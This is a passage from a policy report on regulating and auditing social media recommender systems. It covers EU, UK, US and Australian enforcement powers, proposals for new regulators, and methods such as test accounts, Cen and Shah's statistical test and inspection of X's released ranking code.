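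This still falls well short of a rule about the objective, because TikTok could drop viewing time and build a feed that maximises likes, shares or daily visits. The duty also depends on evidence of risk in a particular service. If TikTok showed that a better dispersion system reduced harmful repetition as much as dropping viewing time would, the Commission would find it harder to insist on the second remedy. Article 35 requires effective and proportionate measures, but it doesn't rank one effective measure above another.

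The legal case for using the duty in this way is reasonable. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026), from the University of Luxembourg, argues that design choices are not neutral technical features and that the DSA's framework for systemic risks clearly covers scrutiny of them. The law's references to recommender design and recommendation criteria support that reading. It would also be odd to require platforms to correct harmful criteria but never let the regulator identify them.

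The stronger objection is that companies had too little warning of what the duty would require. Slaughter and May argue in a client briefing that Articles 34 and 35 "rely on self-incrimination", because a platform must explain why it is dangerous and the Commission then decides whether it has done enough. The firm would expect the law or guidance to define the risks clearly first. A company reading Article 35 in 2022 could have guessed that it might have to adapt its recommender, but not that viewing time would be the problem.

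Dittmer wants much tougher regulation but agrees that the standards aren't clear enough. She argues that the DSA puts regulators at a disadvantage because they have to prove that a company's own risk reports and remedies are inadequate. She would set binding design standards and make companies prove with specific evidence that they meet them. By default, feeds would use preferences that people had expressly stated.

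The European Board for Digital Services could have supplied some of the missing detail in its first report on systemic risks. According to *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), however, the Board listed measures suggested by platforms and civil-society groups without evaluating whether they were reasonable or proportionate. The report also covered only risks that had already occurred, although the DSA applies to foreseeable ones as well. Platforms could find possible remedies in the list but couldn't learn from it which ones the Commission would accept.

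The KIDS Act would replace some of this case-by-case judgement with a written rule for minors. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired the Act's provision on engagement signals. The new rule may demand less than the Commission is asking of TikTok. Its "primary weight" wording could still allow viewing time to play a smaller role in a child's feed, whereas the Commission's November findings call for TikTok to stop using viewing time in recommendations to adults as well as children.

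## Which agencies could police ranking systems, and what powers do they need?

If the European Commission ordered TikTok to stop using viewing time to rank videos, and TikTok said it had stopped, an agency would have to check by reading internal documents, inspecting the running system and examining the results of experiments on users' feeds. If TikTok hadn't complied, the agency would need the power to order a specific change, impose a fine large enough to matter and, as a last resort, suspend the service.

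An agency needs the power to order new tests, or at least to add questions to the tests platforms run. Platforms' own tests mainly measure user activity, so an agency that can only read old results will learn little about regret or compulsive use.

An agency with all these powers may still do the job badly. Companies may capture it, so that it serves their interests instead of the public's. It may lack engineers, or its mandate may overlap with another agency's. Politicians may also pressure it. China's internet regulator, for instance, has plenty of power but little independence from the Communist Party.

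### What existing agencies can do

| Agency | Access to the system | Design changes | Maximum fine | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, inspections, access to algorithms | Can order an end to a breach | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Through a national court, in narrow cases |
| National Digital Services Coordinators | Documents and inspections | Can order an end to a breach | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Through a national court, in narrow cases |
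| Ofcom (Britain) | Documents, inspections, live demonstrations and tests | Can order steps to comply | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Through a court |
| eSafety Commissioner (Australia) | Mainly documents and compulsory reports | Can direct a company to follow an industry code | A$49.5 million | Through a court, after repeated breaches |
| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Documents and compulsory reports | By order or settlement | None for most first breaches; about $53,000 per violation of an order or of certain rules | No direct power |

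The European Commission can order a platform to explain its algorithms and give investigators access to them. Its technical staff include the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in 2023 within the Commission's science service. The centre analyses systems and advises on cases but can't issue decisions. The Commission can demand the results of past experiments and could make a new experiment part of a binding commitment, but the DSA doesn't explicitly give it the power to order one.

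Its power to suspend a service is much weaker. A court can temporarily block access only if a breach continues, causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A feed that only encourages compulsive use wouldn't qualify. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that a European Parliament committee nevertheless urged the Commission to suspend or ban non-compliant apps that endanger minors, if needed. The committee also suggested making senior managers personally liable for serious and repeated failures.

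The Commission's first major DSA fine was €120 million against X, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The case concerned verification badges, an advert archive and researchers' access to data, not X's ranking.

Each EU country also has a Digital Services Coordinator, which supervises smaller platforms established there. Coordinators can't take over the Commission's cases on systemic risk, and national governments have limited room to write stricter rules. *Europe Wants Platforms to Prove They Are Safe for Children* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission told France in July 2026 that its planned ban on social media for under-15s conflicted with the DSA. The Commission's reason was that only the EU can require platforms to enforce age limits.

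In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a practice as "unfair" if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. TikTok would presumably answer that users can avoid any injury by closing the app. The FTC could reply with evidence that people use social media more than they want to, but courts have no settled rule for deciding how much unwanted use counts as an injury.

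The FTC is better at gathering information and enforcing promises. In 2020 it ordered nine social media and video companies to explain their algorithms and data practices, though it took nearly four years to publish its report. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy settlement with the agency. A company that had already settled with the FTC over its ranking system would therefore risk a much larger penalty than one facing its first complaint.

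Australia's eSafety Commissioner can make platforms report on how they meet the government's safety expectations. The expectations have covered the design of recommender systems since 2024, but they aren't binding. The draft Digital Duty of Care Bill would require companies to "ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, a safe online environment".

Michael Davis, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS (2026)), notes that the bill lists recommender systems and endless feeds as harmful design features for children but creates no duty to protect adults from them. He expects platforms to remove recommenders for under-16s and probably for 16- and 17-year-olds. That would leave platforms little reason to develop safer ones. For adults, the government plans to require an opt-out.

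### Ofcom's codes for recommender systems

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 places general duties on platforms and leaves Ofcom, the communications regulator, to set out detailed measures in codes. A company that follows the codes counts as complying with the relevant duties. It can use other methods, but must then record how they meet the law.

Ofcom's children's codes, in force since July 2025, contain three main measures for ranking. Platforms should keep pornography and content likely to promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommendations where the risk of such material is medium or high. They should give low prominence to other harmful material, such as violent posts and dangerous challenges. Large platforms and some riskier ones should also let children give negative feedback on recommended posts, and use it to change what those children see next.

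Under a separate measure in the codes on illegal content, certain platforms that test ranking changes on live users should also measure whether a change would increase exposure to illegal content. Engineers deciding whether to launch a change that raised watch time by 0.5% would then also see its effect on that exposure. But the codes leave the company to decide how much risk is acceptable for that gain.

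These measures are much more specific than Article 35 of the DSA, and a company can start work on them without waiting for an investigation. But they mostly limit types of content and do not change the ranking objective. A platform could follow all of them and still rank a child's feed by predicted viewing time. A "what I eat in a day" video that falls into none of the listed categories could keep appearing, even though the Commission worries about repeated exposure to such videos.

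Ofcom's work also overlaps with that of the Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator. Slaughter and May note that age checks fall under both online safety and privacy rules. An order to limit viewing data could also involve both regulators, and their aims could conflict, because Ofcom might want evidence about individual children that the privacy regulator would rather the platform didn't keep.

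### How the two EU proposals would divide the work

The EU KIDS Act would mostly use existing regulators. Galissaire explains that the DSA's supervisory system would cover social media, video-sharing and gaming platforms, along with app stores. The AI Act's regulators would oversee AI companions and chatbots. Data-protection authorities would keep their role, and each country would choose an authority for video games that the DSA doesn't cover.

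The KIDS Act may help enforcers most by setting more specific rules. Shortly before the proposal appeared, a senior Commission official said that a list of dos and don'ts could speed up DSA enforcement (Brandstätter, 2026, *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says*). An enforcer can show in minutes that autoplay is on by default, whereas the Commission took two years to reach even a preliminary finding that TikTok's measures against compulsive use were inadequate.

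The Digital Fairness Act would make a bigger institutional change. The Commission now coordinates joint actions by national consumer authorities but can't enforce consumer law directly (Xinhua, *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers*, 2026). A companion proposal would let the Commission investigate large cross-border cases and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. National authorities would keep the other cases, with timelines for key steps, and companies outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative (EUbusiness, *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online*, 2026).

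The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls switching from a directive to a regulation a "legal precondition" for central enforcement. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes enabling central enforcement as a more important reason for the switch than the official aim of harmonising the rules.

The Commission could impose much larger fines than national authorities. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum national fine must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. If a company earns €100 billion worldwide, €3 billion of it in those countries, a 4% limit would allow a national fine of €120 million. The Commission could fine it up to €6 billion, 50 times as much.

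The Commission could also update the list of banned manipulative designs itself. Sibony and colleagues welcome this because a regulator could respond to new designs without waiting years for another law. But according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, EU law reserves the "essential elements" of legislation for the Parliament and the member states. If the Commission banned a common ranking method this way, a platform would have good reason to challenge the ban in court.

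The agencies' mandates would overlap. TikTok's autoplay, for example, could breach the DSA as an unmanaged risk, the KIDS Act as a design likely to encourage excessive use by minors, and the Digital Fairness Act if adults couldn't turn it off. The Commission might lead all three cases, with different teams and procedures, or a national consumer authority might handle the Digital Fairness Act case. The KIDS Act requires the authorities to coordinate, but companies will still want to know which one makes the final decision.

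Having both central and national enforcers isn't necessarily a defect. In *The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation*, Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello study how countries implemented the DSA and three other digital laws, and argue that the division between central and national enforcement is much more porous than legal scholars usually assume. A national agency can receive complaints in its own language, spot local problems and pass them to the Commission. This works only if someone has a clear duty to act on the agency's findings.

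### Making platforms prove safety first

In July 2026 an expert panel advising the Commission on child safety proposed a more radical change. In the panel's report, Jörg Fegert of Ulm University Hospital and Maria Melchior of the French research institute INSERM argued that the "burden of proof needs to be on providers, not regulators, parents and children". Services likely to attract children would have to show that they comply before entering the market, and features such as infinite scroll and engagement-based recommendations would be off by default.

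Jahangir reports broad support from children's groups, one of which compared social media to toys and medicines. Galissaire told Jahangir that the requirements should protect adults too, because a platform that can keep its old design for most users has little commercial reason to change it.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a trial finds that a new feed increases compulsive use by 1%, with a margin of error of three percentage points either way. The true effect could be anything from a 2% fall to a 4% rise, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose, whether that was a regulator trying to prove harm or a company trying to prove there was none. In such cases, the panel's proposal would keep the feed away from children.

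No trial can prove that an effect is exactly zero, so the law would have to state how much undetected harm it allows. Drug regulators face the same problem and often ask whether a new treatment is worse than an old one by more than a set margin. Here, the new feed would pass with a margin of 5% but fail with a margin of 3%.

The chosen margin also determines the size of the trial. With n children in each of two equal groups, the margin of error for a difference in average wellbeing is about:

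1.96 × √(2/n) standard deviations

A trial that found no difference at all would need about 3,100 children per group to rule out a harm of 0.05 standard deviations. That is roughly the largest shift that ranking changes usually produce in broad measures. Ruling out a harm of 0.01 would take about 77,000 per group. TikTok could easily find that many teenagers, but a start-up couldn't, so a strict test might protect the largest platforms from competition.

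A service that hasn't launched has no child users to study, so a workable system would need stages, as drug approval does, with a small supervised trial before wider release. Parents and ethics committees would have to accept that the children in the trial would use a feed nobody has yet shown to be safe.

The KIDS Act adopts the panel's approach only for age. Providers must establish that a user is an adult before dropping the protections for minors, but the Commission would still have to establish a breach.

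### Four designs for new bodies

Proposals for new institutions differ mainly on whether an official should approve a ranking system before launch or examine it once people are using it.

| Design | Who decides | When | Who pays | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "FDA for algorithms" | A federal agency | Before launch for the riskiest systems | Probably taxpayers and applicants | Approval may be too slow for software that changes constantly |
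| Digital Platform Commission | Five commissioners, advised by a council | Mostly after launch | Taxpayers | Large platforms could shape the rules |
| Financial-style disclosure | An agency collects reports; users and officials respond | After launch | Companies, plus the agency's costs | Knowing the target doesn't change it |
| Licensed private regulators | Private firms, towards goals set by government | Before or after launch | Regulated companies | Firms may win clients by being lenient |

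In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposes an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. It would classify algorithms by how complex and dangerous they are, set standards for testing and performance, and require disclosure. Only the most dangerous algorithms would need approval before reaching the public. Tutt argues that suing after harm occurs works badly when nobody can easily explain what an algorithm did or who was responsible.

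It is hard to decide what counts as a new product when the product is a social media feed. Meta can change a ranking weight within hours. If every change needed a 60-day review, engineers couldn't quickly correct a weight that was spreading dangerous posts. The FDA has partly solved this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers submit a plan for future updates and then make those updates without a new application. A platform could similarly get approval for a ranking objective and a range of weights, and return to the regulator only if it wanted to add a signal such as viewing time.

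Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, introduced a bill to create a Federal Digital Platform Commission in 2022, and a revised version in 2023. Neither became law. The president would appoint five commissioners with the Senate's approval. They would identify "systemically important" platforms, write rules for them and investigate their algorithms. A council including platform representatives and outside experts would propose codes and technical standards.

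A specialist commission would have clearer responsibility for ranking than the FTC, which also polices mergers and fraud. The council would bring in people who know how the systems work. But the platforms on it would have the best information and the most at stake, and they could favour standards that their own systems already met and smaller rivals couldn't afford to meet. The bill would also need to separate the commission's role clearly from the FTC's, or companies would face two agencies investigating the same design.

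Disclosure would require much less of the state. AI Futures' *A Policy for More Transparent Recommender Systems* compares it to food labels, which help journalists and people with allergies even if most shoppers ignore them. AI Futures' *A (Relatively) Specific Proposal on How to Regulate Algorithmic Disclosure* proposes that large listed companies report to an agency the variables they use and the goal of each ranking stage, much as they now file accounts with a financial regulator. The agency would publish the reports in a standard form.

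A company could ask the agency to keep some details secret for a time, for instance to stop spammers evading a filter, but it would have to show that secrecy served the public. AI Futures also says that companies wouldn't have to reveal trade secrets. That is hard to reconcile with requiring a full description of the ranking goal, which a company may well consider a trade secret. The agency would need the expertise to reject weak claims to secrecy.

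The posts also suggest that disclosure might have discouraged Facebook from dropping effective measures against disinformation after the 2020 US election. It might have, but companies often keep unpopular policies after the public learns of them. An agency that received the report would need a separate power to order Facebook to restore the measures.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company covered by the law would have to hire a licensed regulator. Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper or better methods, and private firms could pay engineers more than a government can.

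It could also reward leniency. Suppose a private regulator has ten clients paying $5 million a year each. By being lenient it could attract two more and raise its income from $50 million to $60 million, but it would lose all of that income if the government found out and withdrew its licence. If p is the chance of being caught, leniency pays when 60 × (1 − p) is greater than 50, or when p is below one in six. The government would therefore need enough skilled staff to catch lenient regulators fairly often, but a shortage of such staff is one reason for using private firms.

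### Money, skills and political pressure

The Commission planned to have about 200 people working on the DSA by the end of 2025. In the 2024 financial year, the FTC had about 1,300 staff and $426 million to cover both consumer protection and competition across most of the American economy. In 2023, Australia set eSafety's regular funding at A$42.5 million a year, which is less than two hours of ByteDance's revenue for 2025 if the company met its reported goal.

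An agency can study a few important decisions and make the company produce the evidence, so it doesn't need to match the platform's workforce. Ofcom can appoint an outside expert to report on a platform and make the platform pay. This is a better safeguard than the arrangement in the American housing case, where Meta proposed its own reviewer. Still, many people who understand large recommender systems have worked, or hope to work, for the companies that run them. Agencies could require a break before staff join a company they have investigated, but a long break would make recruitment harder.

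The largest platforms help pay for DSA supervision through an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. This gives the Commission money that doesn't depend on each year's budget negotiations, but companies can challenge the fee in court. Meta and TikTok did so, and in September 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had set the calculation method through the wrong kind of legal act.

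Neither the Commission nor the FTC is well protected from politics. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, although the law then allowed removal only for misconduct or neglect. That December the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had overseen the DSA, from entering the country. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so it may hesitate to fine an American platform while a deal is at stake.

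The EU could move casework to one of its existing executive agencies, which would partly separate investigators from trade negotiators. But EU case law limits how much discretion the Commission can delegate, so the commissioners would probably still approve the largest fines.

Deadlines would make political delay easier to spot. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Commission officials in June 2026 that enforcement of the rules protecting children online had been "far too slow". The new consumer proposal sets timelines for national authorities, but the DSA sets none for finishing a case against a large platform, so the Commission can leave its TikTok investigation undecided indefinitely.

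## How can an inspector tell what a ranking system optimises?

An inspector checking whether TikTok has stopped optimising for viewing time needs a different kind of access for each way viewing time can affect the feed. Outsiders can test whether past viewing influences the feed by using their own accounts. The inspector needs access to the model to check whether it predicts future viewing, and the company's records of its experiments to check whether managers still favour versions of the feed that raise time in the app.

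### Test accounts

Researchers can create accounts, control them with software and watch how the feed responds. This takes phones and time, but no help from the platform. Suppose two accounts differ only in which posts they linger on. If their feeds differ more than the feeds of two accounts that behave identically, viewing time probably affects the ranking.

*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) automated a test of this kind for likes on TikTok. The software transcribes a video's sound, uses a language model to classify the video's topic and mood, and likes the video if it matches a chosen target. Otherwise it skips to the next one. In each experiment, the software went through at least 100 videos and continued until it had liked four of the last ten. It then scrolled through 50 more without liking any. A control account only scrolled.

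By about the 125th video, the account that sought sad videos about mental health had received twice as many of them as the control account. By the end it had received three times as many, although it had liked none of the last 50 videos. An account that sought sad videos on any subject received about as many sad videos as the control, which suggests that TikTok's system responds more to topics than to moods.

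Le and colleagues ran each of their eight experiments on a single account, so chance may explain some of these differences. They had also designed a version that would learn which actions steer the feed fastest, but it would have needed thousands of videos per topic. TikTok let new accounts like videos only after two to four days of ordinary use, and its bot detection sometimes blocked further viewing.

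Test accounts can also expose false explanations for recommendations. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research on accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok labelled 34% of the videos it showed them "You commented on similar videos". The paper calls for official auditors to use test accounts, but concedes that simulated behaviour is artificial and that other researchers often can't replicate the results.

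A test account can show that a feed responds to likes or viewing, but not what the system optimises. TikTok could have recommended so many sad videos because it predicted that the viewer would watch them for longer, like more of them or rate them well in a survey.

### Feeds donated by users

Volunteers can install a browser extension that records their feeds, or request their data from a platform and pass it on to researchers. The researchers need only the users' consent. Donated feeds show what real people saw, so they are well suited to checking compliance with a rule that limits how many weight-loss videos any teenager sees.

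They are weaker evidence about what the ranking caused. A teenager with many weight-loss videos in her feed may have searched for them or followed people who post them. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and desktop extensions don't record phone use.

Mistakes in labelling can distort the results even more. Le and colleagues checked 126 videos by hand and found that their classifier correctly labelled 87% of those about mental health, but also mislabelled about 26% of the others as mental health. If 5% of a teenager's feed were about mental health, the classifier would label 29% of it that way (0.05 × 0.87 + 0.95 × 0.26), nearly six times the true figure. If it mislabelled only 1% of the other videos, the result would be 5.3%. Newer language models should do much better than the one in this study, but a regulator enforcing a 5% cap would still have to measure the error rate on ordinary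 feeds and correct for it.

### Cen and Shah's test

Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose a test for whether two feeds differ enough for the difference to count as evidence. It works for any rule of the form "the system should behave similarly under inputs x and x′". An input is everything the system uses to choose a feed, such as a viewing history and a list of friends, and it can belong to an invented user. One of their examples is a rule that users who differ only in sexual orientation should see similar adverts. For TikTok, x could describe a teenager who lingers on weight-loss videos, and x′ an otherwise identical teenager who doesn't.

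Cen and Shah define "similarly" by what people do afterwards. A system complies if nobody could confidently tell, from any decisions the two users later made, that their inputs had differed. An inspector can't observe those decisions, but the inputs can affect them only through the feeds, so if the feeds are statistically indistinguishable, the decisions will be too.

The test has four steps:

1. Run the system on both inputs and collect m items from each feed.
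2. Describe each feed by r numbers, together called θ, such as the average and spread of a score. Estimate θ for one feed and θ′ for the other.
3. Measure the gap between the two estimates, giving more weight to differences that a feed of this kind reveals precisely. The weights, I(θ), are called the Fisher information.
4. Fail the platform if the gap reaches a threshold:

(θ − θ′)ᵀ I(θ) (θ − θ′) ≥ (2/m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

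This is a hypothesis test. The inspector assumes that θ and θ′ have the same true value, and rejects that assumption only if the gap between them would be surprising if it were true. The false-alarm rate, ε, is the highest acceptable chance of failing a platform that complies. χ²ᵣ(1 − ε) comes from a standard statistical table, and is 3.84 when comparing a single number at a 5% false-alarm rate.

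Cen and Shah prove that the false-alarm rate stays within ε as m becomes large. When one number describes the feed, no other unbiased test catches more violations at the same false-alarm rate. They recommend using the most precise unbiased estimate of θ, which they compare to the beliefs of the "most gullible user", who believes everything in the feed. If even this user would form much the same beliefs from either of two feeds, the choice between them should have no more effect on anyone else.

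In a simple case, a classifier scores each video by how strongly it promotes weight loss. The scores follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation, so the left side of the formula becomes the squared difference between the two averages divided by the squared standard deviation. The table uses invented scores and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Videos per feed | Average scores | Spread | Gap | Threshold | Result |
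|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38 and 30 | 20 | 0.160 | 0.077 | Fail |
| 100 | 35 and 30 | 20 | 0.063 | 0.077 | Pass |
| 400 | 35 and 30 | 20 | 0.063 | 0.019 | Fail |
| 100 | 38 and 30 | 30 | 0.071 | 0.077 | Pass |

A pass based on 100 videos per feed is weak evidence of compliance. If the feeds' true averages differ by 5 and the spread is 20, the test detects the difference only 42% of the time with 100 videos per feed, but 94% of the time with 400. With enough videos, the test would also fail a platform over a difference too small to matter, so a regulator would have to decide how many to collect.

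The false-alarm rate applies to each pair of inputs separately. If an inspector tests 100 independent pairs at 5% each, a fully compliant platform has a 99% chance of failing at least one. In the basic version of the procedure, a platform fails the whole audit if it fails on one pair. Cen and Shah also describe a version that allows a fixed share of pairs to fail, which would be much fairer to the platform.

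### When compliance costs the platform little

Cen and Shah define the cost of a rule in terms of whatever the platform maximises, such as clicks or viewing time. The cost is the most the platform could get without the rule minus the most it could get while passing the test. It is zero if at least one of the platform's best feeds passes.

Cen and Shah prove that this can happen if some feature of the feed strongly affects the test result but has no effect on the platform's earnings, and if the available content is varied enough. Suppose TikTok's earnings depend on the average scores but not on the spread. It can then turn a fail into a pass without losing money by keeping the averages at 38 and 30 and widening the spread in both feeds from 20 to 30. They conclude that the test gives platforms an incentive to show more diverse content.

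That would be welcome for medical advice or politics, where left- and right-leaning users would both see sources from the other side, but it could be harmful for weight-loss videos. The first teenager's videos have an average score of 38. Increasing the spread from 20 to 30 would raise the share scoring above 80 from 1.8% to 8.1%, so TikTok would pass by showing her more than four times as many of the most extreme videos.

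Cen and Shah also did not test the result in experiments. Their proof of the false-alarm rate assumes that the system draws each item independently, but real feeds deliberately avoid showing similar videos in a row. An inspector could partly correct for this by first running the test on pairs of identical inputs to measure how often it raises a false alarm. Cen and Shah also warn that choosing the wrong features to describe the content could make the test useless.

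To run the test, the inspector needs a way to submit invented user histories and receive the resulting feeds, but doesn't need the code or anyone's personal data. The test still works after the company changes its algorithm. A regulator could demand this access, while other researchers would have to approximate it with test accounts.

The test works much better for rules about inputs than for rules about objectives. If TikTok ignored past viewing but still ranked videos by predicted viewing time, both teenagers would get the same feed and TikTok would pass.

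Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, adapt the test to compare a platform's feed with what the user would see without any filtering, such as a chronological feed. This means lawmakers don't have to define harmful content. But they acknowledge that if someone follows accounts that spread conspiracy theories, the platform would have to keep showing them similar material. TikTok also lacks an obvious unfiltered feed to compare with, because so many of its recommendations come from accounts the user doesn't follow.

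### What the official auditors checked

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors can inspect documents and code and question staff, which gives them far more access than outside researchers have. According to *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), the detailed rules also let them use "measurements, experiments or other checks", but these audits still have no agreed standards.

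Solarova and colleagues studied four reports from the first round, published in 2024. One requirement they examined was that users must be able to choose and change their recommendation options, where a platform offers several. The auditors checked it in very different ways:

| Platform and auditor | What the auditor did |
|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and concluded that the options had an influence |
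| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Confirmed that the options were available and easy to reach |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Tried to establish whether the options worked throughout the audit period, and could not |

KPMG wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to TikTok's recommender systems. TikTok received a negative conclusion and the other platforms received positive ones. This doesn't show that TikTok's controls were worse, because EY didn't report how much YouTube's options changed the feed, and for Meta it checked only that the options existed. A platform that chooses its own auditor therefore has a reason to prefer one that asks easier questions. The same problem arises with the reviewer Meta proposed in the housing case.

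Solarova and colleagues trace the weakness to methods inherited from financial auditing. An accounting control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a recommender keeps learning from new data, so a check on one day is weak evidence of how it will behave during the rest of the year. They read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

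The 2026 reports are now out, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces a searchable library of them. The library should make it easier to see whether auditors have started to measure the effect of users' controls.

### Reading X's code

Reading the code can reveal mechanisms that testing with accounts would not. Bekavac and Mayer examined about 615,000 lines of code that X had released by September 2025. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the component that produced it, checking that the current system still used that component. They could trace no further at 13 points, where the running code depends on a model, list or setting that X did not release.

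The most important omission from X's release is the real ranking weights. The release contains 30 weights, all set to 0.0 by default. With those values, the weighted sum for every post would be zero, so X must set the real weights elsewhere. The release also omits the models that make the predictions.

X's code shows that in 2023 the company multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue tick by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. X has since removed those boosts or left them in code that no longer runs. But the ranking model still receives each author's verification status, which could raise or lower a post's score. X could let researchers find out by scoring the same posts with the status switched on and off.

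Old code can also mislead an inspector. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings that looked like further dead ends. These references belonged to parts of the 2023 system that X no longer used. If they had not checked which parts were still in use, they would have reported mechanisms that had stopped running.

Language models make inspection harder. X's 2025 code can attach 13 labels from its Grok model to each post, including "spam", "low quality" and political inclination. The release contains the filter that removes posts labelled as spam, but not the model, its instructions or a definition of spam. The labels are off by default in the release, and outsiders can't tell whether X has switched them on. According to a comment in the code, the political label is only for metrics. The released ranking code is consistent with that, but systems outside the release could use the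 label differently.

Publishing Grok itself would not fully solve the problem, because X stores one set of labels per post, and running the model again on the same post might produce different ones. An inspector would therefore need the stored labels as well as the model's instructions. The problem is likely to spread, since Meta is also merging language models with its recommenders.

No outsider can confirm that the code X released is the code it runs. Bekavac and Mayer's findings may also be out of date, because X published a rewritten system in January 2026 that they did not analyse.

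### Testing the live system

An inspector with full access could rerun real requests on a copy of the live system. If the copy reproduced the feeds users had received, the inspector would know it matched the original. The inspector would then switch off viewing time in the copy and see what changed.

The result of switching off one component could still mislead an inspector. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) built a film recommender with nine methods of finding candidates and examined why *Mary Poppins* was missing from one user's top ten. Switching off one of the methods made no difference. But when three others were already off, switching it off moved the film to sixth place, because that method had been supporting rival films. Across three datasets, switching off one component at a time identified at most 7.45% of the cases in which a component was responsible for a result.

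If likes and repeat views carry much of the same information as viewing time, removing viewing time may barely change the feed, even if the system relies on it heavily. An inspector would have to test combinations of signals, and 20 signals have more than a million combinations.

Randomised experiments on live users, which a company has to run or allow, can show how a ranking change affects individuals, though not how it affects society as a whole. Records of past experiments are just as useful, because they can show which target managers use.

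Suppose TikTok tested 80 changes last year that moved time in the app and user satisfaction in opposite directions. It launched 34 of the 40 that raised time and five of the 40 that raised satisfaction. An inspector could reasonably conclude that managers were choosing changes by their effect on time in the app, even if the ranking formula contained no viewing signal. The inspector could not tell from these records which changes engineers never tested.

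### Researchers' access under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers request platform data to study systemic risks in the EU. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, which supervises many of the largest platforms, describes two routes in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. For any other data, they need a national regulator to vet them.

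To pass, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and explain why they need it. The regulator then sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. The law applies to a growing list of services, to which the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

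Neither the DSA nor the detailed rules for Article 40 defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit this by offering only aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. A table of average viewing times would be of little use to someone investigating ranking weights. Bekavac and Mayer point out that Article 40 neither mentions nor excludes source code. What they could not find out could serve as a list of precise requests, starting with the live values of the 30 weights, though X would probably object that these are trade secrets. Regulators are in a stronger position because Article 40 separately lets them demand an explanation of how a recommender works.

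Even access to public data has been slow to arrive. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, partly for obstructing researchers. It accepted X's plan to fix this only in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

### Which rules can an inspector check now?

| Rule | Best available method | Can an inspector check it now? |
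|---|---|---|
| Offer a feed without profiling | Test accounts | Yes |
| Make "not interested" work | Test accounts over several weeks | Yes |
| Don't use past viewing | Paired accounts or Cen and Shah's test | Yes, if the effect is large |
| Limit a type of content | Donated feeds or samples from the platform | Only with reliable labels |
| Don't predict viewing time, or limit its weight | Code, live settings and reruns | Only with full access |
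| Assess and reduce risks | Documents and experiment records | Partly |
| Maximise users' long-term value | Experiments and launch records | No |

User controls are the easiest to check because the inspector can operate them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, specifies in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that a platform should stop collecting data for profiling while a user has switched to a feed that isn't based on profiling. An inspector could turn profiling off, linger on guitar videos for a week and turn profiling back on. If guitar videos then appeared much more often than on a matched account, the platform had probably kept building a profile.

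Outsiders can only partly check whether TikTok has met the Commission's demand to stop using viewing time. Comparing paired accounts could reveal a strong effect of past viewing on the feed. To rule out a small effect, or a hidden prediction of future viewing, the Commission would have to use its existing legal power to inspect the live system.

An inspector can establish, for example, whether a company rejected a version of its recommender that scored better in its own surveys, but no method can prove that a recommender maximises users' long-term value. That would require comparing the system with every alternative the company could have built, using a measure of value that everyone accepts. A legislature that wants an enforceable rule about the objective could therefore name a survey measure, require companies to use it when deciding which changes to launch, and make them keep the results.

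## How can regulators prevent compliance on paper only?

A company that has to pass a measured test will look for the cheapest way to pass, which may leave users no better off. Regulators can choose measures that are hard to improve without reducing harm, check the results against other evidence, and make a breach cost the company more than it earns.

### How the number can improve without the outcome

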